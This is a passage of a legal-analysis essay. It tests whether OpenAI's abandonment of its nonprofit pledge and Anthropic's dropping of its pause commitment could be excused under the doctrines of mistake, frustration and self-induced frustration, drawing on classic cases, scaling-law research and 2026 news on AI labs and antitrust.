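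The purpose of the 2019 structure weakens the claim further. OpenAI created the structure because it needed capital, and the main risk in relying on it was that this need would grow. OpenAI could also foresee that investors might come to want ordinary shares, because investors normally get uncapped returns. It had noted in 2019 that no existing legal structure suited it, so it knew it was asking investors to accept something unfamiliar.

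OpenAI's best reply is that a risk can be foreseeable in kind but not in scale. It could say that in 2019 it expected costs to rise, but not that major companies would soon be investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Some case law supports this reply. In *Tatem v. Gamboa* (1939), which the Court of Appeal discussed in *The Sea Angel*, the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War had hired a ship for 30 days. The enemy seized it after two weeks and held it for nearly two months. The judge was willing to assume that both parties to the contract had foreseen that the ship might be seized, but not for so long, and he held that the contract had ended. Courts have reached similar results for long strikes and wartime requisitions, even where the contract mentioned such events.

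Uncertainty about the size of a loss is often part of the risk a party accepts. In a case about a man who died at 84, the Supreme Court of California held that each side had accepted the risk that his life would be longer or shorter than the mortality tables predicted. The scale of an event should therefore help excuse a promisor only if it falls outside the range a reasonable person would have allowed for.

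On that approach, the first surprise is easier to excuse than the second. In 2015 the founders had no experience of their own from which to judge that the true figure might be so far above the sums they were discussing, so the reply about scale is a serious one for that period. By 2019 OpenAI had that experience and had itself measured the growth in computing. It should have allowed for another large increase, even if it could not have known the amount.

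## A discovered mistake versus a changed circumstance

The law distinguishes a change of circumstances after a promise from a mistake, which is a false belief about the facts as they stood when the promise was made. Asking what OpenAI's founders could have foreseen in 2015 assumes that circumstances changed later. But if AI capability had always depended on computing power, that fact did not change in 2017, and the founders only learned that they had been wrong about it.

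The postponement of King Edward VII's coronation led to lawsuits of both kinds, which Lord Phillips later compared in *Great Peace Shipping Ltd. v Tsavliris (International) Ltd* (2002). Henry hired Krell's flat while the procession was still due, so his contract was valid until frustration ended it. In *Griffith v Brymer* (1903), a customer hired a room after the King's doctors had decided to operate, though neither he nor the owner knew this. The judge held that this contract had been void from the start because of common mistake, and the customer recovered the £100 he had paid. Frustration at that time ended only future duties, and Henry did not get back his £25.

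Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention, a state may invalidate its consent to a treaty if it wrongly assumed that some fact or situation existed when it concluded the treaty, and if that assumption was an essential basis of its consent. It cannot rely on Article 48 if its own conduct contributed to the error, or if the circumstances should have alerted it to a possible error. Article 62 is stricter about the basis of consent, because it requires the circumstances to have been an essential basis of the consent of all the parties.

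The American *Restatement* defines a mistake, in section 151, as a belief that is not in accord with the facts. Only beliefs held when the contract was made count, as the legal encyclopedia Am Jur 2d explains in *Contracts § 197*. Under section 152, the disadvantaged side can cancel if both sides were mistaken about a basic assumption and the mistake materially affects the exchange. If only one side was mistaken, section 153 requires something more, such as that the other side had reason to know of the mistake. Section 266 covers impracticability and frustration of purpose caused by obstacles that already existed when the contract was made. If a party had no reason to know of a fact that already made its performance impracticable or defeated its main purpose, its duty never arises.

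### The cow and the diamond

The best-known American case on mistake concerns a cow called Rose 2d of Aberlone. In May 1886 the cattle breeders Hiram Walker & Sons agreed to sell her to Theodore Sherwood, a banker, for five and a half cents a pound, or about $80. They had told him the cattle on that farm were probably barren. Before he collected her, the farm's manager noticed that she seemed to be pregnant, which would make her worth at least $750, and the Walkers refused to hand her over. Justice Morse wrote for the majority in *Theodore C. Sherwood v. Hiram Walker et al* (1887) that a mistake about a mere quality of the thing sold leaves a contract binding. But he thought a barren cow was "substantially a different creature" from a breeding one, so the Walkers could cancel if both sides had believed she was barren.

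Justice Sherwood, dissenting in the same case, sided with the buyer. In his view, the buyer thought the cow might be made to breed, the sellers thought she would not, and neither could be sure, so "each party took his chances". The majority sent the case back for a new trial, where the jury found for the buyer, as Epstein and Eastes (2019) note in *Don't Have a Cow" . . . Or the Restatement (Second)*.

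Two years before the cow case, Wisconsin's highest court held a seller to a much worse bargain. A woman named Wood showed a jeweler a stone that someone had told her was a topaz. He said it might be and offered her a dollar. She refused, but in December 1883 she needed money and came back to sell it to him at that price. The stone was an uncut diamond worth about $700. She offered to return the dollar with ten cents' interest, but the jeweler refused to give the stone back. In *Wood v. Boynton* (1885), Justice Taylor upheld the sale because neither of them had known what the stone was and she had chosen to sell it without investigating further. He added that if the jeweler had paid $500 for a supposed diamond that proved to be a topaz, he could not have got his money back either.

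The sellers' awareness of their own ignorance explains the results better than the size of their mistakes, since the diamond was worth 700 times its price and the cow only about ten times its price. Wood knew that she had not identified the stone, while the Michigan majority thought the Walkers had a definite belief that turned out to be false. The Walkers' use of the word "probably" makes that doubtful, which is why the dissent is persuasive.

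Michigan's highest court limited the cow case to its own facts in *Lenawee County Board of Health v. Messerly* (1982), where Justice Ryan's opinion called the earlier reasoning "inexact and confusing". A couple had bought a small apartment building shortly before the county condemned it for its defective sewage system. The court adopted the *Restatement* rules and asked who bore the risk. It decided that the buyers did, because they had agreed to take the property in its present condition. Epstein and Eastes argue that these rules are no better reasoned than the opinion they replaced, but it is at least easier to decide who bore the risk than whether a mistake concerned the nature of the thing sold.

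### The English test

English law is stricter. In *Bell v Lever Brothers* (1932), a company had paid two employees large sums to give up their jobs, then discovered that they had broken their contracts so badly that it could have dismissed them without paying anything. Neither side had these breaches in mind when they made the deal. The House of Lords let the employees keep the money. Lord Atkin reasoned that the company had received what it paid for, an end to their contracts, even though it would not have paid had it known the truth. Likewise, if both sides wrongly believe that a painting is by an old master, the buyer is bound unless the seller guaranteed that it was. A mistake about quality counts only if it makes the thing "essentially different from the thing as it was believed to be".

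Phillips applied this test to a rescue at sea. In September 1999 a Tsavliris salvage company wanted a ship to stand by a damaged ore carrier in the southern Indian Ocean, in case the crew had to abandon it. It hired the *Great Peace* for at least five days at $16,500 a day. Both sides thought the two ships were close together, and information given to Tsavliris's brokers implied they were about 35 miles apart. The real distance was 410 miles. When Tsavliris found out, it kept the *Great Peace* on hire until it had found a closer ship, then cancelled and refused to pay. The court awarded the owners $82,500 because the *Great Peace* could still have provided several days of escort, and Tsavliris's reaction showed that it still wanted the ship.

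Phillips also explained why claims of common mistake succeed less often than claims of frustration. Neither side is usually responsible for a later event, but someone who promises what is already impossible has often taken responsibility for the facts. In the Australian case *McRae* (1951), a government commission sold the wreck of an oil tanker, and the buyer fitted out an expensive salvage expedition before discovering that there had never been a tanker. The commission could not avoid liability by calling this a shared mistake, because it had promised that the tanker existed. It also had no reasonable grounds for the false belief it had given the buyer.

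### Promising without knowing

The rule of conscious ignorance explains Wood's case. Page states in *The Law Of Contracts* that people who know they lack exact knowledge of a material fact cannot escape a contract on the ground that the fact turned out differently from what they hoped. Section 154 of the *Restatement* likewise puts the risk on a party who knows that its knowledge of the relevant facts is limited but treats it as sufficient. Wood could have kept the stone or had it examined, but she chose to sell it for a dollar without finding out what it was.

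Section 154 limits the rule to the particular facts that the promisor got wrong. Otherwise no mistake would excuse anyone, since all sensible people know that their knowledge is limited. A couple who buy a house without thinking about its drains are assuming that the drains work, but a couple who notice a smell, skip the inspection and buy anyway have accepted the risk. The UK Supreme Court drew a similar line for gifts in *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2013), which also decided *Pitt v Holt*. A careless giver can still ask a court to undo a gift made by mistake, but a giver who deliberately ran the risk of being wrong cannot.

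### Facts and forecasts

A failed prediction is not a mistake in the legal sense. In *Hailpern v. Dryden* (1964), the Colorado Supreme Court refused to cancel the sale of a dry-cleaning business because a mistake must concern an existing fact, not "what the future might bring". The Court of Appeals of Washington applied the same rule in 1970 to people who settle an injury claim and then recover more slowly than they expected, writing that "[p]rognosis is not a fact". A court may set aside the settlement if both sides were wrong about the injury as it was when they settled, but not if they knew of the injury and misjudged how it would develop.

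A mistake can be hard to distinguish from a changed circumstance, as an English tax case shows. Mr Griffiths took tax advice in 2003, aged 73, and put shares worth over £2.6 million into a settlement. His estate would owe no inheritance tax on them if he lived for seven years. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in October 2004, and he died the following April. A judge found, by a narrow margin, that he already had cancer when he made a transfer in February 2004, and set that transfer aside because Mr Griffiths had been mistaken about his health. The UK Supreme Court doubted the result. It pointed out that if the cancer had started after the transfer, he would only have failed to predict it, as he might have failed to predict a fatal road accident. He had also declined the life insurance his advisers recommended, so he had arguably accepted the risk of dying early.

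OpenAI's account raises the same difficulty. AI's dependence on computing power, if it already existed in 2015, resembles the undiagnosed cancer, while a later rise in rivals' spending resembles the road accident.

### How researchers learned that scale mattered

The scaling hypothesis is a claim about how learning systems behave, so if it is true now, it was presumably true in 2015. Most of the systematic evidence for it came later. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained neural networks on increasingly large datasets for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each field, the error followed a power law, meaning every doubling of the data cut the error by roughly the same fraction. Better network designs reduced the error but did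 not seem to change how fast it fell as the data grew.

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended this to model size and computing power in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text. When they used computing power efficiently, the loss *L* fell with the amount of computing *C* roughly as

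*L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>

Ten times the computing cuts a model's loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing. A developer that relies on scale has to keep multiplying its budget to make similar gains, which helps explain why OpenAI's estimates kept rising.

Both papers describe a pattern that neural networks presumably followed before anyone measured it, so they support the view that the founders had been mistaken. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* supports the view that circumstances changed, because the growth it measured came from developers' own behavior, which did change after 2015.

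The dates weaken any claim that OpenAI had discovered a proven fact by 2017. The Baidu paper appeared months after the founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars, and Kaplan's paper appeared after OpenAI had created its capped-profit company. The founders turned out to be right about the importance of scale, and in December 2024 OpenAI reported that models also reason better when they use more computing to work out an answer. But in 2017 the founders were acting on early results and a forecast. Even a law relating computing to prediction errors doesn't show how much AGI would cost, so they still had to forecast that.

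### Sutskever's emails

Emails that OpenAI published in its dispute with Musk give some idea of what its research chief, Sutskever, believed, though OpenAI chose them to support its case. On 19 February 2016, two months after the launch, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He added in parentheses, "computers may be too slow, too, but we can't tell". He wrote that massive clusters were well worth having but mattered less than ideas from top people.

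Sutskever expressed a belief about the relative importance of ideas and clusters, and OpenAI relied on that belief in its 2024 account. If that belief was false, it was a mistake in the legal sense. But he also admitted that he did not know whether computers were fast enough, and on that point he was in Wood's position. Computer speed matters more to the pledge, because a lab whose computers are too slow will need money for better ones.

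The email came after the pledge, and only beliefs held at the time of a promise count, but nothing in the email suggests that the doubt was new. OpenAI's stronger objection could be that an aside by one founder does not show that the organization knowingly took a risk. But Sutskever was the founder best placed to judge, and he sent the email to Musk, Altman and Brockman. Under section 154, it is enough that he knew he had limited knowledge of the fact in question, even if he did not suspect that the cost would run to billions. The founders promised not to need a financial return while their leading researcher could not tell whether progress required faster computers, so they probably bore the risk that it did.

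A common mistake must also be shared, and the evidence on that is mixed. In an email the same day, Musk wondered why researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts", so he too seems to have seen ideas as the main obstacle. But he also thought DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was becoming more likely to succeed "given their resources". The other donors' beliefs are harder to establish, and the public had little to base a belief on apart from what OpenAI told it.

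By 12 July 2017 Sutskever's emphasis had changed. He wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks "were right all along" and had needed modern hardware, and that slow computers might explain all of the field's past failures. This reads like a description of a discovered mistake, but he also wrote that several key ideas were still missing, and he compared computers to particle accelerators, which physicists need but can't use as a substitute for thinking. He had come to expect that researchers with enough hardware would find the right ideas. He had revised his judgment about hardware and ideas, both of which he had always thought useful, and that differs from discovering a factual mistake, such as learning that a supposed topaz is a diamond.

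### What had really changed by 2017

The best evidence for a real change is in Sutskever's update of 12 June 2017. He wrote that in the past, a large cluster let a lab run more experiments but could not make a single large experiment run quickly, so an academic lab could compete with Google. Recently, many research groups had found ways to combine hundreds of processors to run one experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could handle, in about the same time. As a result, a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive. In July he cited a paper from a few months earlier in which Facebook had trained an image-recognition model on 256 graphics processors with almost no loss of efficiency.

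If he was right, OpenAI's 2015 belief may have been roughly true when the founders held it, because ideas did matter more while extra money could not buy faster experiments. This reading fits Brockman's account, in which Musk said in July 2017 that the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The large language models that OpenAI later built also depended on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017, so nobody in 2015 could have been mistaken about how well it would scale.

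The change was less abrupt than the emails suggest, since Google's 2012 experiment with YouTube images had already spread one training run over many processors. Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which he estimated would cost at most $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Donations could have paid for this, but he forecast exponential growth in later years, which would require billions.

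His other forecasts show how little such predictions can be relied on. In the same email he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and OpenAI to have completely solved adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) by the end of August. He also thought AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware. If that figure was too low, it was a failed prediction, and OpenAI can't claim it as a mistake that excuses it from the capped-profit structure it adopted in 2019.

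### The price of each argument

| What OpenAI could say | Kind of claim | What would follow in contract law |
|---|---|---|
| AI always depended on computing, and everyone involved believed otherwise | Mistake about an existing fact | If the mistake is basic enough and OpenAI did not bear the risk, the promise is void or OpenAI can cancel it, and each side returns what it received |
| After 2015, money began to buy much faster progress | Change of circumstances | If the change is great enough, the promise ends from that point |
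| AGI will cost more than donors can give | Forecast | The promise still binds unless the promisee grants a release |

If OpenAI argued that its promise to be a nonprofit rested on a mistake and so had never bound it, it would have trouble keeping the donations it received as one. Wood, similarly, offered the jeweler his dollar back because she could not cancel the sale and keep the price. Arguing from changed circumstances avoids this problem, but OpenAI would have to meet the tests for frustration, and its pledge never became impossible to keep. If all OpenAI has is a forecast, it needs the agreement of whoever holds the right to performance.

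OpenAI might do better under the law of gifts, since the public paid nothing for the pledge. In *Pitt v Holt*, Mrs Pitt had put her brain-injured husband's £1.2 million in damages into a trust after advisers failed to mention the inheritance tax it would incur. The UK Supreme Court set the trust aside. A giver's mistake is enough, even if nobody else shared it, provided it was serious and leaving it uncorrected would be unjust. The court saw no reason to protect a gift as strongly as a bargain. But OpenAI's donors did give something, and the law of gifts also denies relief to those who deliberately ran the risk of being mistaken. That may count against OpenAI, because Sutskever knew there might be a hardware problem, whereas Mrs Pitt had wrongly assumed there was no tax problem.

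Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment can be sorted in the same way. If one company could never have met the highest security standards alone, that was as true in 2023 as in 2026, and Anthropic made a mistake. But it had called its commitments a "current best guess" and had left the higher safety levels to be defined later, so it was aware that it didn't yet know what they would require. It admitted this publicly, which counts in its favor because readers could allow for it. The admission would excuse changes to the details of the safeguards more easily than it would excuse dropping the pause commitment, because the pause was meant for the case in which the safeguards were not ready in time.

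## Changes the promisor helped to cause

A promisor cannot be excused by a change it caused itself, however large or surprising. Without this rule, a singer who regretted agreeing to a concert could burn down the music hall and claim the excuse that the court allowed in *Taylor v Caldwell*. English lawyers call this self-induced frustration. The rule matters here because OpenAI and Anthropic both cite pressure from competitors, and each puts the same pressure on its own competitors.

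### Five trawlers and three licenses

The leading case is the Privy Council's *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), an appeal from Canada. In July 1932 a fishing company renewed its hire of a trawler, the *St. Cuthbert*, for a year. The ship could fish only with an otter trawl, a kind of net that Canadian law allowed only under license. The company ran five such ships, including the *St. Cuthbert*, and applied for five licenses. The government granted three and asked which ships should have them. The company chose three of its other ships, then told the *St. Cuthbert*'s owners that it no longer had to pay for the ship.

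Lord Wright held that the company still owed the hire because it could have obtained a license for the *St. Cuthbert*. Frustration, he wrote, "should not be due to the act or election of the party". He thought the company's reasons for preferring its other ships did not matter. It had broken no duty in choosing them, so even a sensible and lawful choice can rule out an excuse.

The company might have lost anyway, because the licensing law was already in force when it renewed the hire, and it accepted a lower price without asking for a clause to protect itself. The Canadian appeal judges had also relied on these facts. Lord Wright did not disagree with them, but he decided the case on the company's choice alone.

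His reasoning did not settle the harder problem of what would happen if the company had hired all five ships from different owners. With three licenses, two ships had to stay in port, so the company would have had to disappoint two owners whatever it did.

### The barge that sank

That problem arose in the Court of Appeal's *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmuller B.V.* (1990), usually called *The Super Servant Two*. In 1980 Wijsmuller, a specialist carrier, agreed to take a drilling rig from Japan to the North Sea on one of two barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*, whichever it preferred. It planned to use *Super Servant Two*, but that barge sank in the Zaire River in January 1981. Wijsmuller had already promised *Super Servant One* to other customers, so it refused to use it for the rig. It then moved the rig by barge and tug under a new agreement, and each side claimed its losses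 from the other.

The court held that the sinking did not frustrate the contract, even if Wijsmuller was not to blame for the sinking. The contract let Wijsmuller use either barge, and it had chosen to use the surviving one for other customers. Bingham, one of the two judges, required "some outside event or extraneous change of situation" as the cause. The sinking may have been such an event, but Wijsmuller's own decision came between the sinking and its failure to carry the rig. The schedule was not completely fixed either, since *Super Servant One* took over one of the cargoes planned for the lost barge.

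The result is still harsh. *Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses*, a journal comment on the trial judge's ruling in the same case, points out that a supplier who loses part of its stock through an outside event would breach its contracts with whichever customers it could not supply. Under the American Uniform Commercial Code, such a seller may divide the remaining stock among its customers in any fair and reasonable way, and the law excuses the shortfall.

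Under English law, a supplier can protect itself with a suitable clause. Wijsmuller's clause let it cancel for accidents at sea, but Bingham read it as excluding accidents caused by Wijsmuller's own negligence, although the wording was wide enough to include them. The same reasoning could limit the clause about competitors in Anthropic's policy.

### Who has to prove fault

When nobody knows what caused an event, the result depends on which side has to prove the cause. This was the issue in the House of Lords' *Imperial Smelting Corporation, Ltd. v. Joseph Constantine Steamship Line, Ltd* (1941), usually called *Joseph Constantine*. The steamship *Kingswood* was about to load a cargo at Port Pirie, Australia, when a boiler exploded. Both sides agreed that the delay was long enough to defeat the purpose of the voyage, but nobody could establish why the boiler had exploded. The company that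 had hired the ship claimed damages and argued that the owners had to prove they were not at fault. The Lords ruled for the owners because the company had to prove that the owners were at fault.

Viscount Simon also doubted that every kind of fault should rule out the excuse. He imagined an opera singer who loses her voice because she carelessly kept her wet clothes on after being out in the rain, and he left open whether she would be excused. A singer who lost her voice on purpose to get out of a contract would plainly have no excuse.

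American law makes the absence of fault part of its definition of an excuse. The first *Restatement of Contracts*, from 1932, excused a promisor only if it was not "in contributing fault", and section 261 of the 1981 version requires that the event occur "without his fault". Under the official comment to section 261, fault includes negligence and breach of contract, and the promisor is expected to make reasonable efforts to overcome the obstacle. An American court could reach Lord Wright's result by finding that the fishing company had not made a reasonable effort to license the *St. Cuthbert*, even though it would be odd to call the company's choice of ships a fault. American courts also usually require the party that wants an excuse to prove that it qualifies for one.

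The burden of proof matters less for the AI labs than it did for the *Kingswood*'s owners, because the labs have described much of their own part in the race.

### Breach, free choice and partial contribution

Suppose a bakery has promised to supply a school with bread at a fixed price. If its oven fails because it skipped maintenance that the contract required, its own breach caused the problem and it has no excuse. Under Article 62, a state likewise has no excuse if its own breach changed the circumstances. If the bakery sells the oven to pay for a new café, the sale breaches no duty, but the bakery chose to make it, so under *Maritime National Fish* it must still supply the bread. If the bakery expands at the same time as four others, and their combined demand doubles the price of flour, it has only contributed to the change. The cases give much less guidance on that situation.

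The Canary Wharf judgment contains the most useful modern discussion of self-induced frustration. The High Court said that such frustration does not depend on technical questions of fault. A court should ask broadly whether the event was "beyond that party's control or within it", and whether the party had closed off options that might have softened the effect. The judge had already rejected the medicines agency's claim on other grounds, but he added that any frustration would have been self-induced. EU law required the agency to move to Amsterdam, and could also have given it any legal powers it lacked to deal with its London lease. The agency replied that it was not responsible for EU legislation, but the judge answered that it could not rely on that legislation as its reason for leaving and also treat the legislation's content as irrelevant.

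When the promisor caused only part of a change, a sensible approach is to subtract that part and judge the rest on its own. If flour would have risen from $1 to $1.90 a kilo without the bakery's expansion, and rose to $2 with it, the bakery caused only a tenth of the increase and can fairly cite the rest. If its expansion caused 60 cents of the increase, the remaining 40 cents is a 40 percent rise, and courts have rarely accepted a rise of that size as an excuse, even when the promisor did nothing to cause it.

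### How much the labs did to drive the race

The best evidence against OpenAI comes from its own December 2024 post. OpenAI wrote that "in part due to our progress" there was vibrant competition, including commercial products similar to ChatGPT. In the next paragraph, it cited major companies' spending as proof of what it would need. OpenAI took some credit for the competition, then used the cost of competing as a reason to change its structure.

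The post also describes the steps in between. The capped-profit company raised over $100 million in 2019, then $1 billion from Microsoft. By 2020 OpenAI had to show that its technology could earn revenue in order to raise more, so it built its first product. It launched ChatGPT in 2022, and two years later more than 300 million people were using it each week. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. A product with that many users gives other companies an obvious reason to invest, though the timing does not prove that ChatGPT caused the later spending.

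This is more serious for OpenAI if its first change of structure, creating the capped-profit company, broke the nonprofit pledge, because the need for capital in 2024 then arose partly from OpenAI's own breach. Even if it did not break the pledge, OpenAI freely chose to take investors' money and launch ChatGPT. The nonprofit could not attribute those choices to its subsidiary, because it controlled the subsidiary and gave the subsidiary's need for money as the reason for the second change. The medicines agency made a similar argument about the EU, and it failed.

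OpenAI probably did little to cause the costs it cited in 2019. It had no products or revenue in its early years, and the steep growth in computing for AI training began before it existed. It probably did much more to cause the spending it cited in 2024.

In November 2026, critics made stronger accusations against Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the Center's own newsletter, puts their number at more than 1,000.

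The word "quietly" does not fit Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment in February 2026, because the company published a long explanation the same day. The signatories also do not estimate how much Anthropic's rivals would have slowed down if Anthropic had. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). He was well placed to judge the companies' motives, but he does not measure the companies' effect on others either.

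The day after the statement appeared, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion. The money came too late to cause the competition Anthropic had cited in February. But if rivals now spend more in response, Anthropic could hardly describe that increase as an outside event.

Dropping a pledge can itself add to the competitive pressure on AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. By July 2026, several companies had retreated from their safety pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If the circle is real, a company that drops a commitment because of competition helps create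 the same excuse for the next company, and perhaps later for itself.

Anthropic's decision also resembles Wijsmuller's. Anthropic had both its pause commitment and investors and customers who wanted better models. Rivals' progress made a pause more expensive, but Anthropic chose which of these interests to put first. Even under the more lenient American rule on shortages, it would have to show that it had divided the burden fairly between them.

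### "They would have raced anyway"

Both companies can reply that the race would have happened without them. Altman held that view before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told *Time* in 2026 that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

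As an answer to the charge of self-induced change, the argument runs:

1. Competition created the pressure that made the promise so hard to keep.
2. If this company had stayed out or slowed down, its rivals would have competed just as hard.
3. So this company did not cause the pressure.
4. So it may rely on the pressure as an outside event.

The evidence for premise 2 supports only the weaker claim that some kind of race was likely, since Google was rich and already committed to AI in 2015. Altman's email concerned whether someone would build AI, not how soon or at what cost. But OpenAI's 2024 argument depends on how much its rivals were spending then. If ChatGPT caused rivals to invest two years earlier than they otherwise would have, OpenAI helped cause the pressure it cited, even if all of that investment would have come eventually.

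Step 3 does not follow even if premise 2 is true. Suppose five companies each take 100 tons of fish a year from the same bay, and the stock collapses if the total exceeds 300 tons. They would still take 400 tons if any one of them stopped. Each company can truthfully say that the stock would have collapsed even without its catch, yet together they caused the collapse. If this reasoning were enough to excuse one company, it would excuse all five, so it cannot be a sound test of responsibility.

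Wisconsin's highest court addressed this problem in an accident case, *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927). A fire that the railway had started merged with another fire and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railway liable anyway, because otherwise two people who each started a fire could both escape liability by blaming the other.

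AI companies are in much the same position, since each is one of the competitors the others have in mind. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

The counterfactual argument is more useful for deciding what a company should do now. If only one fishing company stays in port, it loses its income and saves no fish. That is a good reason for it to seek an agreement with the others, and perhaps to keep fishing in the meantime. Similarly, the argument may show that other considerations outweigh a promise to pause, but not that the promise has lapsed.

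Altman's email helps to show that OpenAI did not start the race, but it also shows that he expected one seven months before the nonprofit pledge. Competition as such therefore fails Hobbes's test of newness. Before the launch, Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and shift attention toward humanity winning rather than any particular company. The founders evidently saw rivalry as a danger and meant to reduce it, which speaks well of their intentions but makes it harder to present the rivalry as a surprise.

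### Whether the labs could have slowed down together

Five companies fishing the same stock could save it by agreeing to catch less. So whether competition is beyond AI labs' control depends partly on whether they could make a similar agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a pact among the leading labs to slow down.

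In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman supported the call and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Altman also said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described this as a rare moment of agreement between the major labs but noted that other forces were still pushing them to go faster.

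Within days, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's company SpaceX. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down at the expense of paying customers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Companies may lawfully make similar decisions independently, so the subscribers would have to prove that the statements amounted to an agreement.

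The lawsuit partly supports the labs, because it shows that even public calls for restraint carry a legal risk. But the Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. If such talks can go ahead without an exemption, the labs have more control over the race than Amodei's request implies.

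The Canary Wharf judgment suggests how to weigh a request of this kind. The judge discussed an Austrian who rented a flat on the English coast before the First World War and then, as an enemy alien, could not legally live there. The rules allowed exemptions, and the judge thought that if the tenant could have had one and failed to get it, this would be "a major pointer away from frustration". Amodei did ask for an exemption, which helps Anthropic, but he asked about seven months after the company dropped the pause commitment. His request is therefore no evidence that Anthropic tried to coordinate before then, although the administration's response suggests that an earlier request might have failed too.

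Antitrust law also never prevented Anthropic from keeping its promise. The labs may well be unable to control the whole industry's pace without the government's help, but Anthropic had promised only to pause its own work, and a developer that decides independently to slow down needs no waiver. On 30 November, for example, Amodei announced a delay in training the next model. Anthropic, like the fishing company, made its promise with the legal restriction already in place, since the Sherman Act was 133 years old at the time.

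## Promises that state their own exit conditions

A promisor that worries about its competitors can state in the promise what it will do if they behave recklessly. Anthropic did so twice before it dropped its pause commitment. Such an escape clause matters because the default doctrines decide who bears a risk that the promise left open. If the promise covers the risk, courts apply its terms, and the promisor can't easily call the event unforeseen.

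The default rules still govern whatever a clause does not cover. In July 1914 a firm agreed to build a reservoir for London's water board within six years, with extra time for delays however caused. In 1916 the government ordered the firm to stop because of the war. In *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick, Kerr* (1918), the House of Lords held that the contract had ended despite the extra-time clause, because the parties had meant that clause for ordinary delays, not for an interruption long enough to make the job a different one.

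### Force majeure, hardship and withdrawal clauses

A force majeure clause excuses a party when events beyond its control, such as wars, strikes or embargoes, prevent it from performing. That party normally has to prove that the event caused its failure. In *Classic Maritime v Limbungan* (2019), a company had promised to supply iron ore for shipment from Brazil to Malaysia. A dam burst and stopped production at the mine, but the company would not have supplied the ore even if the dam had held, so the English Court of Appeal ruled that the clause did not protect it.

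Many clauses also require the party to try to overcome the obstacle. The UK Supreme Court considered the limits of this duty in *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024). MUR, a shipowner, had agreed to carry bauxite for RTI, which was to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, and MUR stopped providing ships, arguing that the sanctions would delay the dollar payments. The contract's clause covered only events that MUR could not overcome by reasonable endeavors. RTI offered to pay in euros and bear any conversion cost, and the arbitrators thought MUR should have accepted because it would have lost nothing.

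The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for MUR. Before relying on such a clause, a party must make reasonable efforts to keep the contract going as written. It need not accept a substitute for what the contract promised, even an equally good one, unless the contract clearly requires it to. By the same reasoning, a substitute offered by a promisor counts as performance only if the promisee agrees to take it.

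The International Chamber of Commerce's 2020 model hardship clause covers contracts that have become excessively onerous. It first requires the parties to negotiate new terms. If they can't agree, it provides several options, such as letting the affected party end the contract or asking a judge to adapt it.

Treaties often let each state decide whether to leave but set the procedure for leaving. Under Article X of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. This gives other states time to respond and a specific claim to dispute. In January 2003, North Korea tried to avoid the wait by counting its 1993 notice, which it had suspended one day before the withdrawal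 would have taken effect.

### Anthropic's two clauses

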